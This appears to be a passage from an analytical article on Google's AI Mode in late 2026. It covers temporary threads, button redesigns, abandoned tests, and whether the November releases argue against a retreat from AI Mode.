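Google released temporary threads worldwide in desktop and mobile browsers on 17 November. These are AI Mode conversations that don't appear in the user's history, don't draw on past preferences and don't affect later personalization, according to *Google AI Mode gets temporary threads for searches you don't want saved* (Keverenge, 2026). *Google AI Mode Temporary Thread* (Schwartz, 2026) had described them as a test a day earlier, though Schwartz may have been seeing the first stage of the release.

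The new temporary threads count against Steele's suggestion that Google might withhold AI Mode from people it can't track. Keverenge writes that Google describes each thread as completely detached from the user's account. If AI Mode were too unprofitable to offer without personal history, Google would have had little reason to let everyone use it that way. This argument is limited because Google could expect most people to use temporary threads only occasionally, whereas it has no personal history for an incognito visitor.

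*Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google also gave Pro subscribers access to Gemini 4 Carbon, a model it had previously reserved in AI Mode for Ultra subscribers. Rajan Patel confirmed the change. This fits with continued investment in AI Mode, but Google could improve the service for subscribers, who help pay for the computing they use, while limiting it for people who bring in less money.

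On 17 November, Search Engine Watch, which had published one of the November sightings, reported a new test in the opposite direction. In *Google tests table-style questions in AI Overviews that lead to AI Mode*, Sachin Patel (2026) describes questions laid out inside an AI Overview, followed by a button to AI Mode. Four days earlier, Gabe had reported an AI Overview without its "Ask anything" box. Google may have been comparing an AI Overview that doesn't lead users to AI Mode with one that directs them there more strongly, although nobody has shown that the two tests were connected.

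The AI Mode button changed on 25 November. In the 2025 version, clicking it with an empty search box opened a separate AI Mode page, and clicking it after typing a question sent the question to AI Mode. Schwartz found that repeated clicks now switched the homepage between classic search and AI Mode. Switching to AI Mode displayed suggested prompts and opened the sidebar. He compared the new behavior with Yahoo's Pivot Search, announced earlier that month.

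The switch makes AI Mode easier to enter and leave. Its timing is evidence against a retreat, because Google redesigned the button 26 days after Raleigh reported it missing and would have had little reason to do so if it was about to remove the button for everyone. Schwartz does not describe what pressing Enter does after a user has switched to the AI side, so the default described above applies to the ordinary homepage.

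### Tests that Google dropped

The clearest example of an abandoned AI Mode test is the May 2025 design that put the button in place of "I'm Feeling Lucky". Schoon's *Google tests replacing iconic 'I'm Feeling Lucky' with AI Mode button* describes Google trying the button both there and inside the search box. Google told The Verge that this was "just one of many experiments". It released the search box version two months later, and "I'm Feeling Lucky" was still on the homepage in November 2026.

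Google never announced that it had dropped the second design, and it could still return to the idea. Either design would have given AI Mode a homepage button, so the outcome shows that Google discards some layouts but doesn't show that it had doubts about promoting AI Mode.

The Chrome setting that sent address-bar searches to AI Mode is a weaker example. Rajan Patel said it had appeared in error. Gangwar tried the setting in June 2026 in Canary, an early version of Chrome with unfinished features, and reported on it in *Google could make AI Mode the default way to search in Chrome* (2026). In a note attached to the code, the developers described the feature as an exploration with no plans for release. That fits Patel's explanation if engineers built the setting as an experiment and then made it visible by accident.

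Gangwar was not convinced that Google had dropped the idea, because it had described AI Overviews and AI Mode in similar terms before releasing both. The setting affected only people who switched it on, so it was not a test on ordinary users.

Other tests that Google dropped are probably missing from the record, because companies have little reason to announce failed experiments and reporters often stop following a design once people no longer see it. Google may have dropped the "Enter AI Mode" label and the September button without announcing it, or it may still have been testing them.

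### A general retreat or a narrower cut

Google's November releases are strong evidence against a general retreat from AI Mode at that time. Suppose a company preparing such a retreat would still have made these releases 10% of the time, and a company with no such plan 60% of the time. The releases would then reduce the odds of a general retreat to a sixth of what they were before. These numbers are only illustrative, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that would raise the odds.

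The sidebar's release is evidence about Google's intentions in November as well as in August. Google had been testing the shortcuts since August and the sidebar since mid-October, so it may have planned both releases before its shares fell. But it released the sidebar three weeks after the sell-off, and could have postponed it without any explanation to the public.

The releases are much weaker evidence of what Google was trying to learn by hiding the controls. If the test began in late October, Google would have had figures for clicks and ad revenue by mid-November, but not for slow changes in people's habits. It might have released the sidebar before it had the result it wanted. It might also have wanted that result to decide where to put the remaining entry points.

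Everything Google released is also consistent with a narrower cut. The sidebar helps people return to earlier AI searches, so it is of little use to someone with no history, such as a visitor in a new incognito window. Stein's announcement covered only the desktop homepage. Google could have expanded AI Mode there while planning to show fewer entry points to signed-out visitors or on phones. The August test makes a cut for signed-out visitors less likely but doesn't rule one out.

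Google could remove AI features for certain types of query with even less notice. It already varied the September button and the longer AI Overviews from one search to another. If it found that AI Mode earned too little on some product searches, it could hide the tab and the follow-up box for those searches and leave the homepage unchanged. Users would have trouble telling this from the normal variation between results pages. To detect it, someone would have to run the same queries repeatedly over several weeks and record which controls appeared.

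At the start of December, the new behavior of the AI Mode button was still the latest reported change to the entry points.
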